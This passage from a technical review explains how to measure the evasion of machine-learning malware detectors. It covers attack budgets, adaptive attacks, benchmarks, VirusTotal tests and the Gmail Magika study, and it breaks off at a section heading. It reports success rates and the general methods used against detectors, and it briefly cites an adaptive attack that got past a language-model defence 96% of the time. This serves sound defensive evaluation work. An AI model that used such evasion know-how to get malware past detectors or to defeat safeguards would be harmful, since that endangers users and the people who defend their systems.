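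The score also depends on the rest of the benchmark, because the largest change is the maximum over all attacks on all models. Suppose a detector catches every file changed by up to one megabyte and 20% of files changed by more. If the largest change in the benchmark is five megabytes, the detector scores 0.36. Adding an attack that changes files by up to ten megabytes lowers its score to 0.28, even though the detector is the same. Scores from different versions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable, and testers should publish the curve as well as the area.

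Jafari and Shameli-Sendi show how much the choice of budget can matter. With white-box access, they altered the yes-or-no features that describe an Android app, so their budget is the number of features changed. Three of the defences in the table use adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data.

| Defence | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes needed |
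| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Adversarial training on one attack | 51% | 92% | 99% | 10 |
| Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks | 23% | 65% | 97% | 30 |
| PAD (adversarial training and a second model) | 36% | 90% | 95% | 13 |

PAD looks slightly better than training on a mixture of attacks when the number of changes is unlimited, but it is clearly worse at 10 or 50 changes. These are feature-space results, so they don't show that working apps would evade detection as often, but they make it hard to defend choosing a detector from a single column of results.

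### Bytes, queries and time

Counting changed bytes makes more sense for pictures than for malware, because a program is malicious if it does harm, whatever it looks like. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which studies the model that identifies file types in Gmail's malware scanning, gives the example of a comment in a web page's code. The displayed page stays the same no matter how many bytes of the comment are changed.

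Nasr and colleagues report how many bytes each attack changes. Evading a detector is generally easier when more of the file can change, so an attack that succeeds by changing only a few bytes suggests that the model is fragile. The count also lets researchers compare defences on a common scale.

Both uses are reasonable, but bytes are a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. Adding a megabyte of inert filler takes almost no effort, while rewriting a few hundred bytes of code without breaking the program takes skill, yet the filler is by far the larger change in Levenshtein distance. Some of the added bytes may also lie beyond the part of the file that the model reads, as probably happened with BBDnn, in which case the curve stays flat. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* argues that attackers want small files so that the altered version is hard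 to tell from the original, but a detector normally has no original to compare it with.

The number of queries is a more useful measure when an attacker has to probe a live system. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports the average number of queries needed for a successful change. Because this average leaves out failed attempts, it can make a strong detector look weak. Suppose a tester allows 100 queries per file and tries 900 files on each of two detectors. Fifty files evade the first detector after 5 queries each, and 600 evade the second after an average of 40. By this measure, the first looks easier to evade. But dividing all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of evasions gives 1,705 queries per evasion for the first detector and only 90 for the second.

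Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries the system flags as bad hurt the attacker more than others, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They redesigned existing attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of the new attacks needed many more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

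The search for a file that evades detection starts from a detected file and usually stops when the verdict changes, so the detector flags nearly every query before the first success. *EXE-Bench* allows 500 queries, a budget that is therefore most realistic for an attacker who has a private copy of the detector and raises no alarms. For a detector that runs only on the vendor's servers, testers should report flagged queries separately.

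Computing time matters most to an attacker who wants many evasive files. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* timed five attacks. The 2018 framework of Anderson and colleagues took 5.7 seconds per file on average, two versions of GAMMA took 88 and 118 seconds, and two white-box attacks on MalConv took 99 and 169 seconds. The 5.7 seconds excludes the time to train the search beforehand, and each attack's time depends on its settings.

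*PhantomCall* reports successful evasions per hour, which combines speed and success rate. By that measure, an attack with a lower success rate can be the bigger threat. An attack that takes 100 seconds per file and succeeds on one in ten produces 3.6 evasions an hour, while one that takes six seconds and succeeds on one in twenty produces 30. The result depends on the hardware, so it is only useful for comparing attacks run on the same machine.

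### Comparing detectors on a common set of malware

A weak detector can look hard to evade if testers attack each detector only on the files it catches. Attacking every detector on a common malware set, the files that all of them catch at the same false positive rate, can reverse the result, as the invented numbers below show. The example has two detectors and 1,000 malicious files, 580 of which are caught by both.

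| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files caught before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Evasion rate on its own catches | 300 of 900 (33%) | 125 of 600 (21%) |
| Evasion rate on the 580 common files | 100 of 580 (17%) | 120 of 580 (21%) |
| Files caught under attack | 600 | 475 |

Detector A is stronger than B on the files both originally caught, and it stops more malware overall before and after the attack. A seems more fragile when each detector is tested only on the files it originally caught, because A's set includes many borderline files that B never detected and that are easy to push below the threshold.

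*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* compares nine versions of one detector on the same malware set, so all the evasion rates have the same denominator.

But the common set is biased, because the weakest detector largely determines what goes into it. One of the nine versions caught only 31% of unaltered malware on average, compared with 70% for the undefended version. The set therefore consists mostly of blatant malware with scores well above the thresholds, and evasion rates on it are probably lower than they would be on everything the better versions catch.

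The set also shrinks quickly, to between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and the false positive rate. With 54 files, a single evasion changes the evasion rate by almost two percentage points. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* used the same approach for commercial antivirus products and kept 530 files that all of them had detected. It also dropped files for which VirusTotal returned no analysis, for example because the alteration had broken them. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves some of an attack's failures out of the count.

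Testers can limit the bias by reporting each detector's evasion rate on the common set, its evasion rate on the samples it originally caught, and its detection rate under attack.

### How certain a rate is

For a rate well away from 0% and 100%, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of files. In the first example, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/900), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 37% to 43%.

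The formula fails when no file evades, because it gives an interval of zero width. Testers can instead calculate how high the true rate could be and still plausibly produce no evasions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no evasions in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate may still be about 1% after no evasions in 300 files. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 files with no evasions to bring it down to 0.1%.

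This bound assumes that the files are independent, random draws from the malware the detector will face. Malware collections rarely meet that condition because they often contain many near-identical variants of one program. If the 300 files came from 30 families and every member of a family behaved alike, the test would be about as informative as one with 30 independent files, and the true rate could be almost 10%. Malware also changes over time. In the study of drift-adaptive detectors, the MalGuise attack evaded the undefended version 13% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 9 points across five test months. Random choice of files would produce a smaller spread, even in the smallest monthly sets. The researchers also retrained the detector each month, so changes in both the malware and the model may have contributed to the variation.

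The bound also applies only to the attack that the tester ran, at the budget the tester chose. It limits how often that attack would succeed on similar files, but a better attack could succeed more often. *Phantomware* (2026) formally distinguishes two cases. For some malicious files, the detector may catch every working variant, so no attack can succeed. For others, an evasive variant exists, but no finite number of search steps is guaranteed to find it. A count of zero evasions is consistent with both cases, and only a robustness certificate, a proof that covers every change of a stated kind, can distinguish them.

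### A strong detector or a weak test

Researchers working on image classifiers learned to distrust low attack success rates because many resulted from poor attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for that reason, and several of its checks also apply to malware detectors.

One way to check an attack is to raise its budget, meaning how much the attacker may change the input. The success rate should rise or stay the same, because an attacker allowed to make larger changes can still make smaller ones. If it drops, the attack is faulty. Raising the budget also exposes defences that work only against attacks of the strength they were designed for. One detector in the drift study, trained to resist small changes to its input, was fooled on 3% of files by changes of that size and on 76% by changes four times as large.

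Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of search steps and checking that the success rate does not change. Black-box attacks on image classifiers often need more than 100,000 queries, while the malware tests described so far allowed between 10 and about 500. These figures aren't directly comparable, because malware searches choose among far fewer possible changes. Still, few of these tests show that the success rate had levelled off before the queries ran out.

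Another of their checks, that an attack with an unlimited budget should reach 100% success, needs adjusting for malware. An attack on an image classifier can reach 100% by replacing the picture with a different one, but a malware attack has to keep the program working, and its permitted changes might not affect whatever made the detector flag the file. A success rate that levels off at 60% may therefore be the true limit for that class of change rather than a sign of a bug.

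A tester also has to adapt the attack to the defence. The attack that succeeded against PAD only 3.32% of the time had ignored PAD's second model. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed the attack's objective to also search for inputs the second model would pass, its success rate rose to 94.56%. In earlier tests with 15 attacks, PAD's accuracy had stayed above 83%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern in a defence for language models, which let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark and 96% of those produced by a search aimed at that defence.

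A related mistake is to test a defence only against the attack used to train it. In the drift study, training on MalGuise's output cut that attack's success rate from 13% to 5%, but a different attack, which changed the model's numerical input directly, still succeeded every time.

Testers should use several search methods, because it is hard to predict which will work best against a given defence. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran seven. Their success rates ranged from 33% to 97% against the defence trained on a mixture of attacks, and from 37% to 95% against PAD. The weakest method differed between the two defences. A tester who used only the weakest method against either one would have understated the highest success rate by about 60 percentage points.

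Small details of an attack can matter as much as the method. Many attacks produce fractional values, which the tester must round to yes or no to describe an app. Changing only the rounding rule raised one well-known attack's success rate against an undefended network from 49% to 100%. A poor rounding rule can therefore make even an undefended network look fairly robust.

Using several methods also lets testers check the methods themselves. An attacker with white-box access knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. Against the defence trained on a mixture, a method that only queries the model succeeded 83% of the time and one white-box method 33%, which is good evidence that the white-box method was performing badly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) automates part of this diagnosis for white-box attacks with six measurements that reveal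 when a search has gone wrong.

When testers use several attacks, the fairest summary counts a file as evading detection if any attack succeeded on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over reporting a separate average for each attack. Two attacks that each succeed on 30% of files may succeed on the same files, for a combined rate of 30%, or on entirely different ones, for 60%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* used several generators and found evasive versions of 23,239 of 25,204 detected files (92.2%). Adding attacks can only raise the combined rate, so it is hard to interpret without a list of the attacks tried.

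Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack itself by planting a weakness in the defended model. They retrain only the model's last layer, so that at least one permitted change to each test image is guaranteed to change its classification. If the original attack misses this planted weakness, its failure on the real model is not evidence that the real model is robust. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

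A version for malware would be harder to build, since the planted alteration would have to be a working program. A simpler control is to run the attack on a detector that is known to be weak. Before reporting MalGuise's 13% success rate against their own detector, the researchers in the drift study ran it on MalConv and evaded that model more than 90% of the time, as MalGuise's developers had reported, so the attack was working. It may still have been a poor match for their detector, which turns each file into a picture. They think MalGuise's small, local changes hardly show up in that picture. When they altered the picture directly, the same detector failed every time, so the 13% is probably due in large part to the choice of attack.

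## Controlled experiments on research detectors

A low evasion rate can come from a strong detector, a weak attack or an easy set of files. Researchers who train the detector themselves can separate these causes by changing one condition and holding the others fixed. They also know the training data and the threshold, which vendors rarely disclose.

### Thirty detectors, one training set

*EXE-Bench* is the largest comparison of this kind. Ponte and colleagues trained all 30 detectors on the same files, none newer than 2017. Most of the detectors are closely related. One uses boosted trees on EMBER features, and five are neural networks that read raw bytes or a picture made from them. The other 24 are variants of four of those networks, redesigned so that their makers can prove limits on the effect of small changes to a file.

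The trees and plain networks ran at a 1% false positive rate. The 24 variants decide by majority vote, which doesn't fix a false positive rate, so their accuracy figures are for a slightly different operating point.

Each detector received four scores between 0 and 1: an F1 score on held-out files from the training period, an F1 score on later files, the resistance score, and a speed score that is higher for faster detectors. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four.

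| Detector | Held-out files | Later files | Altered files | Speed | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, random-deletion variant | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

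The later files came from a collection gathered in 2022, five years after the training data. Ponte and colleagues sorted them by the build date stored in each file and discarded those with implausible dates, which left about 43,500 files dated 2019 to 2022. Even the tree-based models' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and MalConv's fell by almost half. The best models' scores rose and fell from one four-month period to the next rather than declining steadily.

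These figures are a rough guide to how detectors age. Malware authors can forge build dates, and VirusTotal couldn't supply better dates because it held only a third of the files. The score weights each period by its number of files, and 43% of the files date from the first four months of 2022. The later files also came from a different source than the training files, which probably explains some of the drop.

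Detectors that held up over time did not necessarily resist attack. NGramConv, a small network that looks for short byte patterns, ranked second on later files but close to last on altered ones.

For the attack test, Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 programs from the training period. ResNet18 failed against the weakest attacks in the benchmark. Among the neural networks, resistance depended almost entirely on the underlying design. All seven versions of BBDnn scored between 0.45 and 0.79, and no other network scored above 0.19. The six redesigned versions of BBDnn did worse than the original, even though they faced only attacks tuned to other models. These versions vote on fragments of a program, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that this is the cause. The strongest attacks add pieces of benign programs, which makes many of the fragments look benign.

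The trees were the only detector that did well on every measure. Once the features are computed, retraining the trees takes about four minutes, whereas MalConv took almost 20 hours to train. Fast retraining matters because 29 of the 30 models scored lower on the later files than on the held-out ones.

The benchmark is too limited to establish a general rule in favour of hand-designed features. It includes only one model that uses them and no attacks that rewrite code. It also omits detectors hardened by adversarial training, one of the main defences a vendor might consider, because the fastest published method had needed 5.7 days for fewer than 300,000 files.

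### What the average hides

The last row of the table shows how much the ranking depends on the formula. The random-deletion variant of BBDnn is accurate and fairly hard to fool, but it examines each file 100 times, which takes about three seconds, and it ranks 22nd of 30 on the overall score. It rose to fourth when Ponte and colleagues removed speed from the average, and it is joint eighth by the average rank across the four marks, which they also report.

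The speed mark is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the time per file in seconds. Using seconds reflects a judgement about how much delay matters. If t were in minutes, the variant's speed mark would rise from 0.05 to about 0.95 and its overall score from 0.56 to about 0.78, which would also put it fourth. A delay of three seconds per file is intolerable for a scanner on a laptop but may be fine for a mail server that can hold a message briefly.

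An average also lets high marks offset a very low one. ResNet18 has almost no resistance to altered files but outranks the random-deletion variant because it is fast and accurate on ordinary files. A buyer could instead set a minimum for each mark. Requiring at least 0.6 for resistance leaves four of the 30 detectors. Also requiring at least 0.5 for speed, which corresponds to about 0.7 seconds per file, leaves only the trees and the original BBDnn. Ponte and colleagues publish a dashboard where users can change the weights, which is more useful than the default ranking.

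The benchmark tested ageing and attack separately, so the results don't show whether a model that has aged is also easier to evade.

### When an attack rewrites code

MalGuise (2024) rewrites small parts of a program's code without changing what the program does, a kind of change that the benchmark left out. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* tested it on 10,000 malicious files against three detectors that the researchers had trained on about 170,000 files. Two of them, MalGraph and Magic, analyse a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run, and the third was MalConv.

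MalGuise evaded MalGraph 97% of the time and Magic 99% when it used the detectors' scores to guide its search and the detectors ran at a 1% false positive rate. It did almost as well when it saw only their verdicts. It evaded MalConv only 34% of the time until the researchers limited it to the kinds of added instruction that had succeeded most often, which raised the rate to 98%. Because they based that limit on the attack's own successes, the 98% figure probably overstates its effectiveness.

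Lowering MalConv's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raised the evasion rate of the original version of the attack from 34% to 97%. Ordinary detection fell much less, from 99% to 87%. A vendor that tightens the threshold to avoid false alarms can therefore lose far more protection against an attacker than its ordinary test results suggest.

The researchers ran a random tenth of the evasive files in a sandbox and compared each file's system calls with those of its original. They allowed for about as much difference as they saw between two runs of the same unaltered program. By this test, over 91% of the files kept their behaviour. An estimated 90% of files both evaded MalGraph and kept their behaviour, and 93% did so for Magic. An older attack tested the same way preserved behaviour in only 39% to 51% of its evasive files.

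The detectors failed against changes that a search had chosen to evade them, but three off-the-shelf packing tools did poorly. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the tools evaded any detector more than 3.3% of the time.

These results are historical and do not predict how other detectors will perform. MalGuise evaded the picture-based detector in the 2026 drift study only 13% of the time. *EXE-Bench*'s picture-based model uses the same type of network, yet it had almost no resistance to added content. Knowing that a detector is picture-based or graph-based is of little use in judging its robustness without also knowing the attack.

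### Whether hardening carries over

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* examined a detector that is retrained every month and designed to keep up with new malware when few labels are available. The researchers trained each month's model on malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 labelled files from the current month, and tested it on the next month's files. The test was demanding because 27% to 50% of the malware families in a given month had not appeared the month before.

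The researchers compared the undefended detector with eight hardened versions. Six were trained on small changes to the numbers the model receives, in three variants at two strengths. Two were trained on real files altered by MalGuise. The table shows averages over five test months and false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Training | Evaded by strong numerical changes | Evaded by MalGuise | Ordinary malware detected | Hours to train |
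| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak numerical changes, old and new malware | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong numerical changes, old and new malware | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise files, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise files, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. Training on MalGuise files gave no protection against numerical changes. The six versions trained on numerical changes let MalGuise files through 10% to 15% of the time, which is not a clear improvement on 12.9% because the rate varied by about nine points from month to month.

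The second of these failures matters more in practice because only MalGuise produces working files. A developer who hardens a model against numerical changes, which is more common and takes fewer resources, could report a large gain that gives customers no added protection.

Training on altered versions of the newest malware barely reduced detection of ordinary malware. Altering the old malware too cut MalGuise's success rate by only two more percentage points, but the detector then missed more than two-thirds of ordinary malware and took 77 times as long to train as the undefended version.

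If every malicious file were a MalGuise variant, the undefended detector would catch about 61% of the malware, the one hardened on new malware about 66%, and the one hardened on both about 30%, despite having the lowest evasion rate. These estimates are approximate because the evasion rates come from the more blatant malware that all nine versions detected.

MalGuise had reported a different trade-off. Retraining its three detectors with altered files hardly changed ordinary detection, but the attack still succeeded 55%, 83% and 51% of the time. Ordinary detection may have suffered more in the drift study because that study replaced the original files with altered ones, while MalGuise added altered files to the training data. In the version of the drift study that reduced ordinary detection most, the model was no longer trained on the old malware in its original form. Nobody has compared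 the two methods directly, so this explanation is a guess.

Like PAD, four other Android defences with a second model failed against an adapted attack by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi. The attack got past all four more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changed features and always succeeded with 20, though again only in the feature space.

### Chains of detectors and models that watch behaviour

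In their September 2026 study, Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions of the OBELISK chain. The standard version sends every file the first two layers don't flag to the slow dynamic stage. The other 36 let the static model clear some files as benign, and differ in how readily it does so and in how much data each layer trained on. All 37 ran at a false positive rate of about 1%.

On ordinary files, the most efficient version caught about 96% of malware and was the fastest to train. The standard version took more than four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Under attack, however, the standard version was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and the family trained on the least data was the weakest.

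The researchers traced this loss to particular layers. In the version that used the fewest resources, the dynamic model was trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers. Moderate reductions did much less harm. On average, the best setting in the same family detected less than 10% fewer attacks than the standard version.

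Signatures contributed more under attack than on ordinary files. They correctly classified only about 13% of the ordinary test files, roughly half of which were benign, but stopped a far larger share of attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures. Part of that protection may be an artefact of the test, since the content the attack added sometimes matched a signature on its own.

Attacks also slowed the system even when they failed, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the dynamic stage. The robustness figures are upper limits because Ponte and colleagues tuned their altered files to a substitute or to the first layers, then replayed them on the whole chain. An attack that queried the complete system should do at least as well, but waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long.

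*Tarallo* attacked a model that judges a program by the sequence of requests it makes while running, the same kind of model that OBELISK uses as its final defence. The attack added harmless requests to the programs, and 89% of the modified programs kept their original behaviour.

With full knowledge of the detector, the framework reached its headline success rate of 99% (72 of 73 runs) only under the narrowest limits on what the attack could add and which programs it could use. When those limits were relaxed, the better of two strategies succeeded in 65% of 1,571 runs and the other in 57% of 1,414. The relaxed limits let in programs whose behaviour varied more between runs, so an addition that worked in one run could fail in the next.

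The researchers then replayed files tuned to the first detector on a second one, which they treated as unknown. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it. That detector's makers recommend a 0.1% false positive rate, but at that setting it couldn't reliably recognise the original malware, so the researchers accepted rates of 10% to 32.5%. No vendor could ship a detector that flags a tenth of benign programs. At the 10% setting, the better strategy's result rests on 57 runs, which could come from as few as 12 files because each file ran up to five times. *Tarallo* is good evidence that attacks on behaviour-based models can work on real programs, but it gives only a weak indication of how often they do.

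### What contestants found that searches missed

Automated searches explore only the changes their designers thought of. Public contests can test detectors against other changes, because contestants may use any method that keeps the malware working.

The first contest ran in August 2019. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a task that gave contestants 50 malicious files and full access to three learning-based detectors. Contestants earned one point each time a file got past a detector, for a maximum of 150. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports that the company's chief product officer, Jakub Debski, scored 133, or 89%. The score was still provisional because the organisers had had trouble with the testing environment.

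In Thinkst's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), the abstract of a talk about the contests, the organisers say it was "not that hard" to find one generic method that got past all three detectors. Most automated searches start again with every file, but a person who finds a reusable method can disguise the next thousand files with almost no extra work. A per-file evasion rate doesn't capture this, and a high average number of queries per file may make a detector seem more secure than it is.

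In 2020 contestants had to query the detectors, and the organisers broke ties in favour of whoever used fewer queries. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* describes how one team got past two models, including one it had built itself. The team then changed the way it disguised the programs and got past all three. The organisers joked that entering the defenders' contest improves a team's chances in the attackers' contest, and inside knowledge of a model is indeed an advantage.

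The contestants' methods included packing, which *EXE-Bench* left out. Packing did badly in the MalGuise experiment, but that experiment used standard tools at their default settings, while contestants could adjust their packing until it worked. The models also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a test should not dismiss a type of modification because the off-the-shelf version fails.

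By 2021 the organisers were trying to bring people and automated tools together. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced a six-week contest with a bonus prize for the best entry that extended Counterfit, the company's open-source tool for testing machine-learning models. The contest now also covered phishing pages, and CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* lists two employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky as winners of that part.

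Contests can prove that a way past a detector exists, but they are poor at measuring how common such ways are, because entrants are self-selected and spend as much time as they like. The cleanest check would be to give skilled people and an automated search the same files, detector and number of queries, which none of these contests did.

### What control buys

Controlled experiments let researchers identify causes. The MalGuise team disabled each half of its method in turn. Either half alone evaded MalGraph and Magic less than 5% of the time, while the two together did so more than 97% of the time, so the method's success depended on combining them. The drift study kept the network and the test files the same and varied only the hardening, so researchers can attribute the 39-point loss in ordinary detection to one particular defence.

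Controlled experiments also make comparisons fair. Many of these studies test MalConv, but each team trained its own copy on its own files, and published evasion rates against it range from a third of files to nearly all. *EXE-Bench* trains MalConv and BBDnn on the same data, so a difference between them can't come from the training data.

Research detectors differ from the products people install. OBELISK's signature layer has 236 rules from public sources, while a vendor can write new ones every day. Research detectors also don't change during a test, but a vendor may notice a burst of similar files and respond. The benign files are less varied than those on customers' machines. In the drift study they came from clean copies of Windows and common applications, and because they had no reliable dates, the researchers assumed that benign software doesn't change over time. A threshold that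 gives 1% false alarms on such files could give more on customers' old, unusual and home-made programs.

Among these gaps, extra layers and quick updates should make a product harder to evade than a research model, while a stricter threshold should make it easier. Adding a safety margin to a laboratory result therefore can't give a product's evasion rate. Measuring that rate requires testing the product itself.

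## Tests of commercial products and live systems, and what real attackers do

Testers have far less control over an experiment on a commercial product than over one on their own model. They usually can't see the product's threshold, its training data or how many detection layers contribute to a verdict, and the vendor may change any of these during the test. However, they are testing a product that people use.

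### Sixty engines at once

VirusTotal is the easiest way to test many commercial engines, because one submission returns about 70 verdicts. Sun, Wang and colleagues used it to test engines on altered Android apps in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (2021).

Their framework starts from a model the tester owns. It uses SHAP, an explanation method that assigns each feature of an app a share of the model's score, to choose features that matter to the verdict and that a tester can change safely. It then changes them in real apps by adding material that never runs. On the researchers' own boosted-tree model, detection fell from 96.87% to 14.36%. A simpler method, which chose features by how often they occur in benign and malicious apps, lowered it only to 76.88%.

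The researchers then submitted the apps to the 60 VirusTotal engines that were available throughout the test.

| Apps submitted | Engines that flagged the average app | Engines that passed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original malware | 33.69 | 26.31 |
| Altered, features chosen by frequency | 27.35 | 32.65 |
| Altered, features chosen by explanation | 23.31 | 36.69 |

Sun and colleagues report that the attack bypassed an average of 36.69 out of 60 engines, but 26.31 had already missed the unaltered malware. The alteration reduced the number of engines flagging the average app by 10.38, or about 31% of those that had caught the original.

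The explanation method accounts for only part of that loss. Choosing features by frequency reduced the number of engines flagging the apps by 6.34, and the explanation method reduced it by about four more. Some engines may also have stopped flagging the apps because the researchers had rebuilt them. The originals came from a well-studied public collection, so vendors had had time to write signatures for those exact files, and any rebuilt file has a new fingerprint. Submitting apps that had been rebuilt but not otherwise changed would have measured this effect.

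The average also hides large differences between engines. Sun and colleagues set aside ten engines that caught fewer than half of the originals. Of the other 50, five lost no detections to the explanation-guided attack, while some lost most of theirs. The engines were anonymised, so customers can't tell from the study how their own product did.

They also withheld the generator and the altered apps, except for academic uses that their ethics committee approves. Both decisions keep useful information from criminals but make the result hard to check. For instance, the researchers argued that the apps still worked because the added material never runs. Scano and colleagues later found that many rebuilt Android apps crash or lose functions, so running the altered apps would be a useful test.

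### What a VirusTotal verdict can stand for

A VirusTotal verdict comes from scanning a stored file, but an installed product can also watch what the program does after it starts. Sun and colleagues note that dynamic analysis could still catch the apps they altered, because their changes don't hide malicious behaviour at run time. The difference between the two kinds of test can be large. In the MAB-Malware tests, two products blocked altered ransomware only when it was launched.

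VirusTotal also receives the file without its context, so an engine can't consider who sent it or which web address it came from. Vendors may choose different settings for the site than for their customers. Stricter settings would make a product look better on VirusTotal than it is, and more lenient ones would make it look worse, but testers can't tell which settings a vendor uses.

A set of 60 engines contains fewer than 60 independent detectors, because some vendors license another company's engine, belong to the same owner or share detection data. Joyce and colleagues allowed for this by counting only unrelated products when they labelled the EMBER2024 files. Without this correction, a test can count one failure several times under different brand names.

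Verdicts also change as vendors update their products, and not every engine returns a result every time. Testers can reduce these problems by submitting the originals, a rebuilt control batch and the altered files at about the same time, and by counting only engines that flagged the original. Even then, the result applies only to those scanning engines on that date. Antivirus test labs get closer to a customer's experience by installing each product and launching the malware on the machine.

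### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested one model in the live Gmail service and then helped to repair it. Gmail checks email attachments in stages because running a thorough scanner on every one would take too much computing power. It first runs a quick signature check. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDF documents.

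One of the type identifiers is a neural network called Magika. If it misidentifies a file's type, the file can go to a scanner that has not learned to recognise the malware in it. Google reported that Magika improved file-type identification by 12% over the earlier rules, allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files, and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%. Magika's developers had warned that they hadn't designed it to resist attack.

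Google had also released Magika as open source, and the deployed model was the same as the public one. The researchers checked this by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. They therefore had white-box access, as would anyone who downloaded the model.

Researchers measured misidentification on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types Magika recognised at the time. When they ignored whether a file still worked, changing five bytes was enough to fool the model 90% of the time. When they tested seven common formats and required files to remain valid, reaching 90% took 13 bytes, and the attack always succeeded with no limit on bytes. So few bytes are enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size, and 13 bytes are about 0.8% of that.

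The 90% is a misrouting rate, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox. The 1,130 files came from Magika's general test data, which covers ordinary file types. The researchers confirmed that malicious functions survived only in the files they used for their demonstration. A misrouted file still has to get past whatever scanner receives it, and Gmail has other filters.

Those filters made the attack harder. Gmail's interface refuses some kinds of attachment immediately, and simple rules appear to send others straight to the matching scanner, regardless of Magika's output. The researchers inferred these rules from Gmail's behaviour, so they may have missed others. Getting past the filters also had a drawback for the attacker, because some recipients' computers might then have been unable to open the file without help.

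In their one end-to-end demonstration, the researchers took a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular scanners had failed to detect, so that signature checks would be unlikely to stop it. They altered it and sent it through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived. This proves that a route through the complete system existed, which a test of Magika alone could not have done. But a success rate cannot be estimated from one file, and because scanners already missed this file, the test does not show how Gmail would have handled better-known malware.

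Nasr and colleagues had permission from the Gmail team before they tested the attack on the live system. They sent malware only to accounts they controlled, worked with the product team on a fix, and got the team's approval to publish. They released the defence code but kept the attack code private, though universities can request it.

### How the defence was chosen

Nasr and colleagues tested several defences against an attacker who no longer has the deployed model and must train imitations of it. The simplest was to retrain Magika and keep the new version private. An attacker with one imitation who changed ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against the public model. But an attacker who trained more imitations and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success rate. Secretly varying which parts of a file the model reads also failed,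 because an attacker with enough imitations still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Adversarial training against changes of ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Even a loss of two percentage points affects many people when a service scans billions of emails a day. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

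The researchers chose a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs at least ten. Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs, and accuracy fell as the researchers added rounds. One round kept most of the accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file. If an attacker trains imitations with other keys, they respond differently from the real model. With 512 imitations and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Google then deployed the defence in Gmail.

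Part of the drop from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes came from no longer publishing the model that Gmail runs, rather than from the scrambling. The first attacker had an exact copy of the deployed model, while the second had only imitations. The secret key adds protection against an attacker who can build many imitations. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stole the key, or who could test enough files on the live system, might still do much better than 20%.

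They wanted the router to stop being the easiest part of Gmail to attack, and they did not claim to have made it immune. That is a sensible aim for a component, but they did not measure how hard the other parts are to evade, so it is unclear whether they met it.

### The Cylance case

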